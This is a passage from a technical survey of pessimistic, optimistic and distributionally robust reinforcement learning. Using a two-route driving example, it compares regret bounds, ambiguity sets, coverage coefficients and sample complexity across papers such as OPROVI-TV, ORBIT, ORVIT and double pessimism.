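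They tested the argument on a small grid of 64 cells and on four simplified Atari games. In the grid, planning with a penalty based on the amount of data for each action did better than plug-in planning or imitating the policy that produced the data. For the games, they had no reliable measure of a neural network's uncertainty, so they penalized departures from the policy that had produced the data. Plug-in planning did well when that policy acted largely at random and badly when it was nearly optimal. The penalized planner did well with data from good policies and sometimes improved on them. In Freeway, however, it was barely better than imitation, even with data on which the plug-in planner was close to optimal.

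The game results are averages over only three runs. Buckman and colleagues note that tuning the penalty by testing policies in the environment would violate the restriction to a fixed dataset, yet they chose their penalties by a small manual search.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) instead compare regret with the uncertainty that the data leave about the path of the best policy. Part of any planner's regret comes from this uncertainty, which they call intrinsic. Another part comes from spurious correlation, their term for the mechanism behind the optimizer's curse.

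Their algorithm runs value iteration backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) from the estimated value of each action. With high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the error in that estimate. The planner then doesn't overestimate the policy it chooses, and

regret ≤ 2 × expected sum of Γ along the path of the best policy

In a small deterministic environment, Γ is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the action appears in the data. If every step of the best path appears a hundred times as often, the bound falls to about a tenth. Poorly recorded actions off that path don't affect the bound, so the agent needs good coverage of only the best policy, although it doesn't know in advance which policy that is.

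Jin and colleagues also prove a lower limit on regret. For any algorithm, there is an environment and a dataset for which the ratio of regret to uncertainty along the best path averages at least some constant. In environments where transitions and rewards are linear functions of known features, their algorithm matches this limit up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. They conclude that its learned policy is the "best effort" possible from the dataset.

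### Regret relative to difficulty

Xiao and colleagues dispute that conclusion because optimistic rules are also minimax optimal when regret is not rescaled. They divide the regret in each environment by that environment's difficulty, which is the smallest average error that a generally reliable estimator can achieve when the best action is known and only its value must be estimated. The pessimistic rule's regret is at most a logarithmic factor times this difficulty, while the regret of the plug-in and optimistic rules can exceed it by an arbitrarily large factor.

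The pessimist's advantage follows from three inequalities. Suppose the true value of each action is within a margin b(i) of its estimate. The action the pessimist takes is worth at least its lower limit. That limit is at least as high as the best action's lower limit, because the pessimist takes the action with the highest one. The best action's lower limit is at most 2b below its true value, where b is the margin for the best action. Hence

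pessimist's regret ≤ 2 × margin for the best action

If route A is best, its two-sided margin of 0.122 limits the regret to 0.244. If route B is best, its margin of 0.612 gives a limit of 1.224, which is useless because the regret cannot exceed 1.

A similar argument for the optimist gives a limit of twice the margin for the action *it takes*. The optimist may have chosen that action because its margin was wide, and with a fixed dataset the margin never narrows.

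This does justify pessimism, but the criterion favours pessimism from the start. It gives less weight to a large regret when the best action appears only a few times in the data, which is when a pessimistic agent tends to miss it. An agent looking for good actions that have rarely been tried has no reason to accept that weighting. Xiao and colleagues describe their result cautiously, as showing that pessimism is beneficial when the data are informative about the value of the best action.

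### Which criterion favours which rule

The choice between the two routes depends on the planner's criterion. Suppose A's true rate is 0.6 and its record stays at 60 successes in 100 trips, but B's four trips can turn out any way. The plug-in planner takes B after three or four successes. The optimist, using the upper limits at 90% confidence, takes B unless all four trips failed. The pessimist never takes B, because even four successes give B a lower limit of 0.464, below A's 0.493.

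| Criterion | Plug-in | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, uniform prior on B | 0.660 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| Average success rate, sceptical prior on B | 0.582 | 0.385 | 0.600 |
| Lowest success rate over all true rates of B | 0.563 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
| Highest regret over all true rates of B | 0.039 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

The pessimist has the highest guaranteed success rate but also the highest worst-case regret, which occurs if B always succeeds. The plug-in planner has by far the lowest worst-case regret, and under the uniform prior it makes the same choices as a Bayesian agent, so no other rule has a higher average success rate. Under the sceptical Beta(5, 15) prior, B is never worth taking after only four trips, and the pessimist also has the highest average success rate.

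The pessimist again does better when performance is judged relative to the problem's difficulty. If A is the better route, the agent already has a fairly good estimate of its value from a hundred trips, so taking B is penalised heavily. If B is better, staying on A is penalised less, because four trips are too few to estimate B's value well.

The optimist comes last or next to last in every row, but it can still be the best rule for a particular environment. If B's true rate is 0.9, for example, the optimist's regret is almost zero, compared with 0.016 for the plug-in planner and 0.3 for the pessimist. Without further data, optimism improves average results only if rarely tried options are usually better than their records, or if optimism makes the decision steadier, as in the inventory problem.

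The first two rows differ only in the prior, so an agent that cares about average reward has to judge whether little-tried options are usually worse than familiar ones. The trip counts may help it decide. If experienced drivers made 100 trips on A and only 4 on B because they had heard bad things about B, the imbalance is evidence against B, and the sceptical prior is closer to the truth. If they used A out of habit, or because it starts nearer the depot, the imbalance is not evidence about how often trips on B succeed.

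## When the agent can still collect data

If the agent can still make practice trips, it can drive route B more often to find out whether B's short record is misleading. It can use optimism to choose the practice trips and a worst case to choose the policy it will use once practice is over (the deployed policy).

An agent can handle estimation error and a change in conditions separately. It accounts for estimation error by giving each plan a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate. It also takes the worst case over an ambiguity set whose radius stays fixed, because data collected in summer, for example, can't correct for January conditions.

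With a total variation radius of 0.1 for both routes, the worst-case success rates were 0.50 for A and 0.65 for B. To choose a practice trip, the agent adds each route's one-sided margin at 90% confidence to its worst-case rate. This gives 0.607 for A and more than 1 for B, so the agent drives B. If it had to deploy a route today, it could subtract the margins instead. That gives 0.393 for A and 0.114 for B, so it would deploy A.

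### Situations that practice never reaches

This approach works only if the agent can collect the data that the worst case requires during practice. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that sometimes it can't. Their counterexample has two states, good and bad, and lasts three steps. The agent starts in the good state and gets a reward of 1 for each step there and 0 for each step in the bad state. During practice, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one of two actions leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

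The good state is like normal driving, the bad state is like a skid, and the two actions are like two ways to steer. On a dry practice road, the car never skids. In the worst-case environment within a total variation radius of ρ, the car skids with probability ρ at each step of normal driving, and its chance of recovering from a skid is lower by ρ.

Let p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1. At the second step, normal driving is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in the worst case. A skid is worth 0.7 with the right steering and 0.1 with the wrong steering. From the start, the worst-case value with the right steering is

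1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.78

and with the wrong steering it is 2.72. The difference is small, but practice never reveals which steering is right. Whatever method the agent uses, there is one version of the environment in which it loses at least 0.03 per episode on average, where an episode is one run of the task. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Regret here means the shortfall in the worst-case value of the policies the agent tries, not the reward it loses in practice.

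An agent that only drives on the dry road doesn't have this problem, because it never needs to steer out of a skid. The problem is easy to solve if the agent has a simulator that it can start in any state, since it can start the simulator in a skid and try both actions.

Making skids possible in practice doesn't help much if they are very rare. If their probability is 2^(−N) for episodes of N steps, an agent with 20-step episodes would need about a million visits to the good state to see one skid. Dong and colleagues claimed in an earlier paper that learning is efficient whenever every state can follow every other in practice, but Lu and colleagues found an error in the proof.

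*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio, C. For each policy, step and state, the probability of being in that state in the worst-case environment is divided by the probability of being there in practice. C is the largest of these ratios. If a skid has a probability of 0.001 in practice and 0.101 in the worst case, C is at least 101.

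The regret of their algorithm, ORBIT, grows with √(CT) over T episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor in general. In their hardest cases, C is 4^A for A actions, so the lower bound on regret contains a factor of 2^A, which is about 1,000 for ten actions. In a small simulated task with three steps and ten actions, a higher C also led to worse policies after the same number of episodes.

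### Fail states

Skids cause difficulty because the worst-case environment sends the agent to a state where its choice still matters. Lu and colleagues rule this out with the vanishing-minimal-value assumption, under which at least one state has a worst-case value of zero even under the best policy. The worst case under total variation moves probability to the least valuable state. If that state is worth nothing whatever the agent does, the agent doesn't need to know how to act there.

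The assumption holds if the task has fail states, which give no reward and which the agent can't leave in practice. It can also hold without fail states. For example, suppose the only way to get a reward from some state is a transition with a probability of exactly ρ. The worst-case environment removes that transition, so the state is worth zero, although the agent sometimes leaves it in practice.

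Lu and colleagues explain the benefit by showing that, under their assumption, the worst case equals 1−ρ times the worst case over a different set, in which no outcome is more than 1/(1−ρ) times as likely as in practice. The earlier example had three next states worth 10, 6 and 0, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its worst case at a radius of 0.1 was 5.8. In the worst case over the new set, the probabilities of the two lower states rise to 0.333 and 0.222, so the expected value is 6.44, and 0.9 × 6.44 is again 5.8. Over several steps, the increases in probability multiply, but so do the factors of 0.9, which cancel them. A state that is very rare in practice therefore has little effect on the worst-case value.

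The assumption is plausible when failure ends the task or when most states give no reward. Lu and colleagues apply it to a warehouse that enters an emergency state and earns no further reward if its backlog of orders grows too large. The assumption is much less plausible when recovery is possible but takes skill, such as when a car skids.

An agent could add an imaginary fail state to its model. This changes nothing when the radius is zero, but lowers the worst-case value when the radius is positive. In the skid example, the value becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. This is a valid lower bound and only 0.07 below the best worst-case value, but it is the same with either steering, so the agent still hasn't learned how to steer.

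### Optimistic robust planning

For tasks that satisfy the assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm called OPROVI-TV. In each episode, the agent goes through five steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities of the practice environment from observed frequencies. If it has never tried an action in some state, it gives all next states equal probability.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes worst-case values with the robust Bellman equation. For each action, it takes a probability of ρ away from the most valuable next states and counts that share as worth zero.
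3. It adds a bonus to each value and caps the result. The bonus is larger when the action has few trials and when the possible next states differ widely in value.
4. It follows the policy with the highest resulting values for one episode.
5. It adds the new transitions to its record.

The agent also computes lower estimates by subtracting the bonus, but it uses them only to set the size of the bonus. At the end, the algorithm returns one of the policies it has tried, chosen at random. This is good enough because their average regret is small after many episodes.

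A failed trip on either route is a fail state, so the assumption holds. With the margins as the bonus, the agent keeps practising on B until B's optimistic value drops below 0.607. For example, after 14 successes in 28 trips on B, this value would be 0.40 + 0.203 = 0.603, and the agent would go back to A.

For S states, A actions and T episodes of N steps each, the regret is at most proportional to

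√(min(N, 1/ρ) N² S A T)

ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less as T grows. The number of episodes the agent needs to get within ε of the best worst-case value is proportional to min(N, 1/ρ) N² S A / ε². At N = 100, a radius of 0.1 reduces this number to a tenth of what it is at a radius of zero. The worst-case environment moves a tenth of the probability to a worthless state at every step, so the agent can expect at most about ten rewarding steps. Errors about later steps then matter less.

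### Learning without fail states

Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT*, try to do without fail states and without a limit on C. Their algorithm is also optimistic robust planning, but it uses chi-square or KL sets. These sets exclude any outcome that never happens in practice, so for a dry road the worst-case environment contains no skids. If skids have a small probability x in practice, a chi-square set of radius ρ raises it to at most

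x + √(ρx(1−x))

At a radius of 0.05, a probability of 0.001 rises only to 0.008. The extended version of the paper, *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (2025), explains the choice of sets similarly, by attributing the difficulty with rare states to total variation. ORVIT plans for a set of environments in which skids stay impossible or rare, so it doesn't solve the skid problem.

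For chi-square sets, Ghosh and colleagues give a regret bound proportional to √(N⁴(1+ρ)SAT), which matches their lower bound up to logarithms. It depends on the radius instead of C. For KL sets, the bound is proportional to

√(N⁴ e^(2N²) SAT / (mρ²))

where m is the smallest positive transition probability in the practice environment. With ten-step episodes, e^(2N²) is about 10^87, so the bound has no practical use.

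The chi-square bound seems unlikely to hold in general, because small changes in probability can multiply over a long episode. Suppose the environment flips a fair coin at each of 40 steps. The first tails sends the agent to a good state for the rest of the episode, but 40 heads in a row lead to a choice between a mediocre action and a bad one. At a chi-square radius of 1, the worst-case environment can make every flip land heads, so a policy's worst-case value depends entirely on that choice, even though with a fair coin the agent faces it in only about one in a trillion episodes.

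Each extra flip doubles the practice the agent needs, but the ORVIT bound implies that this amount grows only as a power of the episode length. The bound must therefore omit a factor that can grow exponentially with episode length, or hold only under a further assumption. The example agrees with the results of He and colleagues, whose lower bound for chi-square sets does include C.

The effect is weaker at small radii. At a radius of 0.05, which Ghosh and colleagues used in their chi-square experiments, a state that the agent reaches with 2% probability in practice can become certain after 80 steps, the longest horizon they tested. ORVIT had lower regret in these experiments than ORBIT and a method with no robustness. But the experiments used a betting game, in which the player can go bankrupt, and a small frozen lake with holes in the ice. Both games can end in failure, so the results provide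 little evidence of how well the method works without fail states.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends optimistic robust planning to problems with too many states to count. Its regret bound depends on how complex the possible value functions are, not on the number of states. The method also covers total variation sets, but these need an extra assumption to rule out outcomes that are impossible in practice.

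### An adversary that acts during practice

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi et al., 2021) introduced an earlier method for neural models, RH-UCRL. It collects data on the worst case by having a fictitious adversary interfere with the task while the agent trains. The algorithm makes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of how well each policy would do under interference. The agent is optimistic about errors in its model but assumes the most harmful interference, so it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate under that interference. The adversary uses the pessimistic estimate to decide how to interfere.

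The agent and the adversary both act during training, so the agent also learns about the situations that the adversary causes. On the dry road, an adversary that could jerk the steering wheel would cause skids, and the agent could learn to recover from them. The adversary must be able to produce the relevant disturbances in practice, so this method would be of little use if the danger were snow and the agent could practise only in summer.

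Curi and colleagues proved regret bounds for RH-UCRL and reported that it outperformed other robust deep learning methods. Without interference, its policies also often did better than those of non-robust methods. They took this as a sign that the algorithm improves exploration.

The later work on OPROVI-TV, ORBIT and ORVIT deals with agents that can't produce the worst case during practice. Lu and colleagues also consider a two-player game in which the opponent acts during practice and can adapt to the agent's past play, but the worst-case changes to the environment don't appear until deployment. Their method for this game again assumes that the lowest worst-case value is zero.

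### When practice can do lasting damage

In OPROVI-TV, ORBIT and ORVIT, the agent starts again after each episode, so if it crashes in a simulator, it loses at most the rest of one episode. A car wrecked on a real road doesn't return to the start, so the fail states that make robust learning easier in a simulator become states the agent can't leave.

A worst-case objective doesn't make practice safer either. The exploration bonus still sends the agent onto the old bridge that nobody has crossed, even though a cautious rule would never choose that route for deployment on the current evidence.

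Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in their work on large state spaces that unsafe exploration is often unacceptable in a real environment and that the agent has to perform well throughout training. They measure this with regret, but regret can grow slowly and still allow many failures. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10-step episodes and a radius of 0.1, the bound for OPROVI-TV over 10,000 episodes is about 14,000, even without its constants and logarithms. No policy in such a task can have a worst-case value above 6.5, so the bound would allow more than 2,000 episodes with policies whose worst-case value is zero.

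An agent that practises in the real world needs a separate restriction on exploration, such as Moldovan and Abbeel's return requirement or a mentor. In a simulator, it can cross the bridge any number of times, but those crossings are evidence about the real bridge only if the simulator models it correctly.

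## What the reference distribution must satisfy

If a simulator models the old bridge wrongly, a million simulated crossings give the agent a precise estimate of the wrong success rate. Planning for the worst case within some radius of that estimate protects the agent only if the true rate is within that radius. The protection therefore depends on how the agent obtained its reference distribution, and calculating the worst case cannot reveal a fault in the data behind it.

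### Independent data from a stable process

The margin of 0.107 for route A rests on the assumption that the 100 recorded trips are independent draws with one fixed success rate. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) makes the same assumption for more general data. It uses a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution, and builds an ambiguity set from every distribution the test doesn't reject. If the test rejects the true distribution at most 10% of the time, the set contains it with probability at least 90%. When it does, the worst-case value of whatever plan the agent chooses is a lower limit on the plan's true value. The paper also shows that any set with such a guarantee is the confidence region of some test.

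An exact binomial test keeps every success rate for B that gives at least a 10% chance of three or more successes in four trips. The lowest such rate is 0.320, and the corresponding rate for A is about 0.53. Both are higher than the limits from Hoeffding's inequality (0.214 for B and 0.493 for A), and the robust planner still chooses A.

Trips whose outcomes share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent trips. Suppose ten trips took place on each of ten days, and roadworks determined every outcome on a given day. The record then holds only ten independent outcomes, six of them successes, so A's margin is 0.339 and its lower limit is 0.261. Weaker dependence widens the margin less. If outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the observed rate is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as for independent trips, and the margin is roughly 0.148.

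Each state in a multi-step task depends on the one before, so theorems assume independence in some other form. The offline analysis by Chen and colleagues assumes that transitions are drawn separately. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) requires only that complete runs are independent and come from one policy in one environment.

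The number of trips must not depend on their outcomes either. A record of three successes followed by a failure could come from a driver who tries route B until it first fails and then stops. If B's true success rate is 0.5, the success rates in such records average 0.307, even though each trip is a fair draw. An agent that uses its results so far to decide when to stop needs margins that hold for every number of trips at once. UCRL2 uses such margins, which are wider than those for a number of trips fixed in advance.

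Old data can also come from before a road changed. A might succeed on 35 of its first 50 trips and 25 of its last 50, a gap that would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. An agent that drops the first 50 trips gets an estimate of 0.50 with a margin of 0.152, so its lower limit falls to 0.348.

### Coverage of the plan

Independent data tell the agent only about the situations they include. To measure coverage, Chen and colleagues compare two frequencies. Let d*(s, a) be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let d_data(s, a) be the probability that a recorded transition starts with that state and action. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is

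C* = max over s and a of d*(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

The concentrability ratio equals 1 if the data match the best policy exactly, and it is infinite if the best policy does something the data can never include. Earlier work assumed all-policy concentrability, which requires a limit on this ratio for every policy, so the data must cover everything any policy could do.

If the trip counts reflect the underlying frequencies, C* is 104/100 = 1.04 when A is the better route and 104/4 = 26 when B is better. The all-policy coefficient is 26 in both cases, because one of the policies always takes B.

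For S states and an effective horizon H, an offline agent needs about SC*H³/ε² transitions to get within ε of the best policy, ignoring constants and logarithms. The pessimistic method achieves this without knowing C*, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer transitions in general. With ten actions per state and a C* close to 1, the agent needs about a tenth of the samples it would need if it tried every action equally often in a simulator, because the data concentrate on what the best policy does.

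A plug-in planner can do badly even when the record covers the best plan well, as Buckman and colleagues' example with 1,000 actions showed. Chen and colleagues give a version with two actions, worth 1 and 0, in which the worse action is observed only once, with noise. C* is then almost 1, but the plug-in planner loses at least 0.075 on average however long the record gets.

A robust planner needs wider coverage than C* measures, since its plan also has to work in environments that differ from the one in the data. Blanchet and colleagues define robust partial coverage by the coefficient

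C_rob = max over steps and over P in U of E_data[ (d_P(s, a) / d_data(s, a))² ]

where U is the ambiguity set around the true training environment and d_P(s, a) is how often the best robust policy would take action a in state s at that step if the environment were P. The data need to cover only this one policy, but they must cover it in every environment in the set.

Suppose the best robust policy itself produced the data, and the car skidded in 0.1% of cases at some step. In the worst case within a total variation set of radius 0.1, the chance of a skid rises to 10.1%. The coefficient, which is the average squared ratio of the worst-case probabilities to those in the data, is then 0.001 × 101² + 0.999 × 0.90², or about 11, compared with 1 without robustness. The bound on regret grows with the square root of the coefficient, so it is about 3.3 times as high. If the car could never skid when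 the data were collected, the coefficient is infinite. Online agents face the same difficulty on a dry practice road. It matters less when a skid leads to a fail state.

### Outcomes missing from the record

If all four recorded trips on B had succeeded, the estimated probability of success would be 1. As the comparison of the two orders showed, a KL set measured from the alternative to the estimate would then contain only the estimate itself. Increasing the radius, the usual remedy for a short record, would not add any other distributions.

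In the reversed order, the lower limit at a radius of ln(10)/4 is 0.562. This is the success rate at which four successes in a row have a probability of 10%, so an exact binomial test gives the same limit.

Bertsimas and colleagues mention a survey that classifies divergences by whether they can "suppress" recorded outcomes (give them zero probability) or "pop" unrecorded ones (give them positive probability). The table classifies the sets used so far this way, at the same radii as before, and shows what happens to B's lower limit if a fifth trip fails.

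| Set | Can suppress | Can pop | 4 successes in 4 | 4 successes in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, alternative to estimate | Yes | No | 1 | 0.358 |
| Chi-square | Yes | No | 1 | 0.416 |
| KL, estimate to alternative | No | Yes | 0.562 | 0.333 |
| Total variation | Yes | Yes | 0.464 | 0.320 |

With the first two sets, a single failure lowers the limit by about 0.6, because it makes failure possible in the model for the first time. These sets suit an agent that knows its reference distribution includes everything that can happen, as in a board game with known rules. An agent that has made four trips on an unfamiliar road doesn't know whether its distribution is complete.

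Total variation has the opposite weakness. Its worst case can move probability to any state, including physically unreachable ones, such as the far side of a city after one second of driving. The planner then partly guards against impossible events.

Suppressing outcomes can also cause trouble. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) studies tasks that never end, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step. For KL sets, it proves that the best worst-case average is the same from every starting state only if the agent can move between all the states that matter in the reference environment and the radius is small enough to keep every transition possible. A KL set can suppress an outcome of probability p once its radius reaches ln(1/(1−p)), which is about 0.01 when p is 1%. If that outcome is the only way out of a bad region, a radius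 of 0.02 lets the worst case trap the agent there. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius is enough for the paper's result.

Wasserstein sets can also add unrecorded outcomes, but the probability they can give those outcomes depends on how far they are from the recorded ones. Suppose the four successful trips on B arrived 1, 2, 5 and 20 minutes before the deadline, and the radius is half a minute. In the worst case, making the first trip late uses 1 × 1/4 minute of the radius, and the remaining quarter of a minute is enough to make half of the second trip's probability late. The lower limit on the probability of success is then 0.625. If the trips had arrived 20, 25, 30 and 40 minutes early, the same radius would give a lower limit of 0.975, although both records show four successes in four trips.

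Planning against every distribution within a given radius of the reference works only if the distance reflects how easily one outcome could turn into another. For arrival times, the difference in minutes is a reasonable choice. For camera images, the difference in pixel values would put black ice close to wet asphalt and the same dry road by day and by night far apart. The planner would guard against harmless changes before dangerous ones. The radius is measured in units of the chosen distance, so it can't be carried over from one task to another.

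### A record from the wrong conditions

Suppose route A's 100 trips were all in dry weather, where its true success rate is 0.60. In rain the rate is 0.30, and half of the future trips will be in rain. The true rate across all future trips is then 0.45, which is below the robust limit of 0.493.

More dry trips make the limit worse, because the set shrinks around a biased estimate. With 50 trips and the same observed rate, the limit would have been 0.448, which is valid only because the margin for sampling error happens to be wide enough to cover the bias. With 10,000 trips, the margin is too narrow to cover it, and the limit is 0.589.

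As during practice, the agent can avoid this by handling estimation error and changes in conditions separately. With a fixed record, it takes a worst case for each, which Blanchet and colleagues call double pessimism. The value of a policy π is then

min over P in the confidence region of [ min over P′ in U(P) of V(π, P′) ]

The confidence region contains the models of the training environment that are plausible given the data. In the main method, these are the models whose average squared distance from the maximum-likelihood estimate, over the recorded states and actions, is below a limit that shrinks roughly as 1/n for n recorded runs. U(P) contains the environments that the agent might face if P is the training environment, and its radius stays fixed as n grows. With good robust coverage, the policy's loss in worst-case value shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The proof assumes that the agent can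 represent the training environment, but it doesn't require the agent to be able to represent the environments in U(P).

For a single route and total variation, the two radii simply add up. The table assumes that the observed dry-weather rate stays at 0.60.

| Dry trips | Sampling radius only | Plus a fixed 0.10 | Plus a fixed 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.448 | 0.348 | 0.298 |
| 100 | 0.493 | 0.393 | 0.343 |
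| 1,000 | 0.566 | 0.466 | 0.416 |
| 10,000 | 0.589 | 0.489 | 0.439 |

The fixed radius must be at least 0.15, which is the share of rainy trips multiplied by the fall in the success rate. A radius of 0.10 is too small, but this does no harm until the record is long enough for the limit to rise above 0.45. An agent that checks its limits before then could conclude that 0.10 is enough.

If both routes get the same allowance, their limits fall by the same amount and the agent's choice doesn't change. The allowance changes the choice only if rain disrupts one route more than the other.

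A few rainy trips would help far more than thousands of dry ones. Suppose the agent adds ten trips in rain, three of them successful. Pooling all 110 trips gives an estimate of 0.573 and a limit of 0.470, which is still too high. If the agent instead gives dry and rainy weather equal weight, its estimate is 0.45. Half of that estimate depends on only ten trips, so the margin widens to 0.178 and the limit is 0.272. To weight the trips this way, the agent must have recorded the weather and must know how often it will rain.

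### Setting the radius

A confidence level sets the sampling radius directly, which suits an agent that needs a reliable lower limit. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that people usually pick the level without regard to the data or the objective. They see no reason why a 95% set should lead to decisions that do well on new data, and they cite examples where such sets do badly. Their objection is sound if the agent wants a high average reward, which is a different goal from a valid lower limit.

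Cross-validation selects a radius for its average performance. The agent plans on part of its data with several radii and keeps the radius whose plans do best on the rest. With only four trips on B, little data is left for testing. Bertsimas and colleagues criticize a related method, which uses half of the data for planning and the other half to calculate a limit on the plan's true value. They show that the usual formula for this limit, which relies on Student's t distribution, can fail badly in moderate samples. If two trips on B are held out and both succeed, their standard deviation is zero and the formula gives a lower limit of 1.

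Cross-validation also can't detect a difference that is absent from the record. If every recorded trip took place in dry weather, the held-out trips did too, and the test won't show that the agent should allow for rain. An agent with data from several seasons can hold out one whole season at a time to measure how much conditions change between seasons. But five years of data include only five winters, so the agent has only five examples of how winters vary, however many trips it made in each.

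Another method starts from the lowest reward the agent would accept. Suppose it needs a success rate of at least 0.40. Route A's estimate can then be 0.20 too high, and route B's 0.35 too high. At 90% confidence, sampling error could account for 0.107 of A's margin and more than all of B's. That leaves A a margin of 0.093 for changes in conditions, so the agent has to judge whether the weather could lower A's success rate by more than that. In the rain example, the rate falls by 0.15, which is more than the remaining margin.

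Gotoh and colleagues propose choosing the radius by computing the best robust plan at many radii and plotting each plan's expected value against its sensitivity to model error. For KL and chi-square sets, this sensitivity depends on how variable the reward is. The planner stops at the radius where reducing sensitivity further would lower expected value too much. If every reduction lowers expected value substantially, changing the problem may help more than changing the radius. In their inventory example, a contract that lets the shop return unsold stock lowers its sensitivity directly.

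The curve isn't much use for the two routes, because it doesn't account for the number of trips behind each estimate. Route B has the higher estimate and the less variable reward, so it looks better at every radius. The method suits problems like the inventory example, where one record of demand is equally informative about every possible order.

When all the data come from one set of conditions, the agent has to set the fixed radius using judgement or evidence from elsewhere, such as how much rain slows traffic on similar roads. It can split the judgement into parts that are easier to check. For example, if it believes that at most 70% of future trips will be in rain, and that rain lowers the success rate by at most 0.30, it needs a fixed radius of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

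### Choosing the centre

The simplest reference distribution is the observed frequencies of outcomes. These are accurate for outcomes that appear often, but they give zero probability to any outcome that hasn't happened yet, and data from one situation doesn't inform the estimates for another.

A parametric centre, which fits a formula with a few adjustable numbers, can fill such gaps. For example, the agent could assume that rain lowers the success rate of every route by the same amount. If it has seen A fall from 0.60 to 0.30 but has no data on B in rain, it would predict 0.45 there. If B runs mostly through a tunnel, the formula is misspecified, and more data on A will not correct the prediction. Blanchet and colleagues apply double pessimism to several classes of model, including neural networks, and each analysis assumes that the training environment belongs to the class.

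Summary figures such as the mean and variance can also define a set of distributions. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that planning with such sets doesn't generally converge to the best decision as the data grow. A shop that knows the exact mean and variance of demand still can't tell how often demand falls below 250, so its set remains wide. Sets from suitable goodness-of-fit tests narrow down to the true distribution. In the researchers' inventory and portfolio experiments, decisions based on these sets varied much less than plug-in decisions in small and moderate samples, with comparable or better results.

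With a Bayesian centre, an outcome missing from the data no longer has zero probability. After four successes in four trips, the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.833. A KL set around it, measured from the alternative to the centre with the usual radius of ln(10)/4, extends down to a success probability of 0.352. But this lower limit depends heavily on the prior. A Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, equivalent to a tenth of a success and a tenth of a failure, gives a centre of 0.976 and a limit of 0.683. The radius is also no longer justified, because ln(10)/4 was a confidence radius around the observed frequency, not the posterior mean. An agent that needs a confidence statement would have to derive a new radius for the new centre.

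Some records contain errors, but a small share of false entries can't move a contamination-resistant centre far. Suppose 99 trips on A took 30 minutes each and a faulty clock recorded 3,000 minutes for one more. The mean is 59.7 minutes, while the median is still 30. For success rates, no such estimate can identify the false entries, since a wrongly recorded success looks like any other. If up to 5 of the 100 entries may be wrong, the agent has to widen the radius by 0.05, which lowers A's limit to 0.443.

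Resistant estimates can work against robust planning. If the 3,000 minutes were real, because the vehicle broke down and waited two days for a part, the median ignores the very outcome that the worst case should include. A set that can't add unrecorded outcomes would then never restore it. An agent should therefore discard extreme records only if it has some independent reason to think that they are false. (The hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism avoid the choice of a centre altogether, but someone still has to decide which distributions they allow.)

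### How much data each set requires

The amount of data needed to learn a robust policy depends strongly on how the agent measures distance. The results below assume that the agent can sample every action in every state equally often, and that each state and action has a separate set. Without robustness, such an agent needs about SAH³/ε² samples to get within ε of the best policy, where A is the number of actions. The table gives multiples of that number at an effective horizon of 100 and a radius of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the table, p is the smallest positive transition probability in the reference environment, and ranges run from the proven lower bound to the proven upper bound.

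| Set | Multiple of the non-robust sample size |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | 11 to 33 |
| KL, p = 0.05 | 11 to 45 |
| KL, p = 0.001 | 11 to 665 |

The rows show how differently the sets respond to estimation error, but not which set an agent should use, because the same radius allows changes of different sizes under different distances. For total variation, Chen and colleagues give a multiple of min(1, 1/(ρH)) for radius ρ, with a matching lower bound. For chi-square, the multiple is between 1 + ρH and 1 + max(√ρ, ρ)H.

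The difference comes from how an error in the centre affects the worst case. Suppose a bad outcome has a true probability of 0.01. An agent with 100 samples has a 37% chance of never seeing it and estimating its probability as zero. At a radius of 0.1, the worst case assigns these probabilities to the outcome:

| Set | Around the true 0.01 | Around an estimate of 0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
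| Chi-square | 0.041 | 0 | 0.041 |
| KL, alternative to estimate | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 |

The error stays the same size under total variation but becomes eight times as large under KL. A total variation worst case also reduces the effect of errors about later steps, as with OPROVI-TV.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give the current results for KL sets, measured from the alternative to the reference distribution. Early bounds grew exponentially with the horizon, and the best later one was proportional to H⁴/p. For a radius of at most 1, their upper bound is the non-robust number times

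min(e^(2ρ/p), 1 + 2√ρ/p, 2/p) + √ρ·H

When ρ is below both p and 1/H², this is a constant, so a very small amount of robustness costs no more than a constant factor in data. For radii from 1/H up to ln(1/p), the lower bound is the non-robust number times

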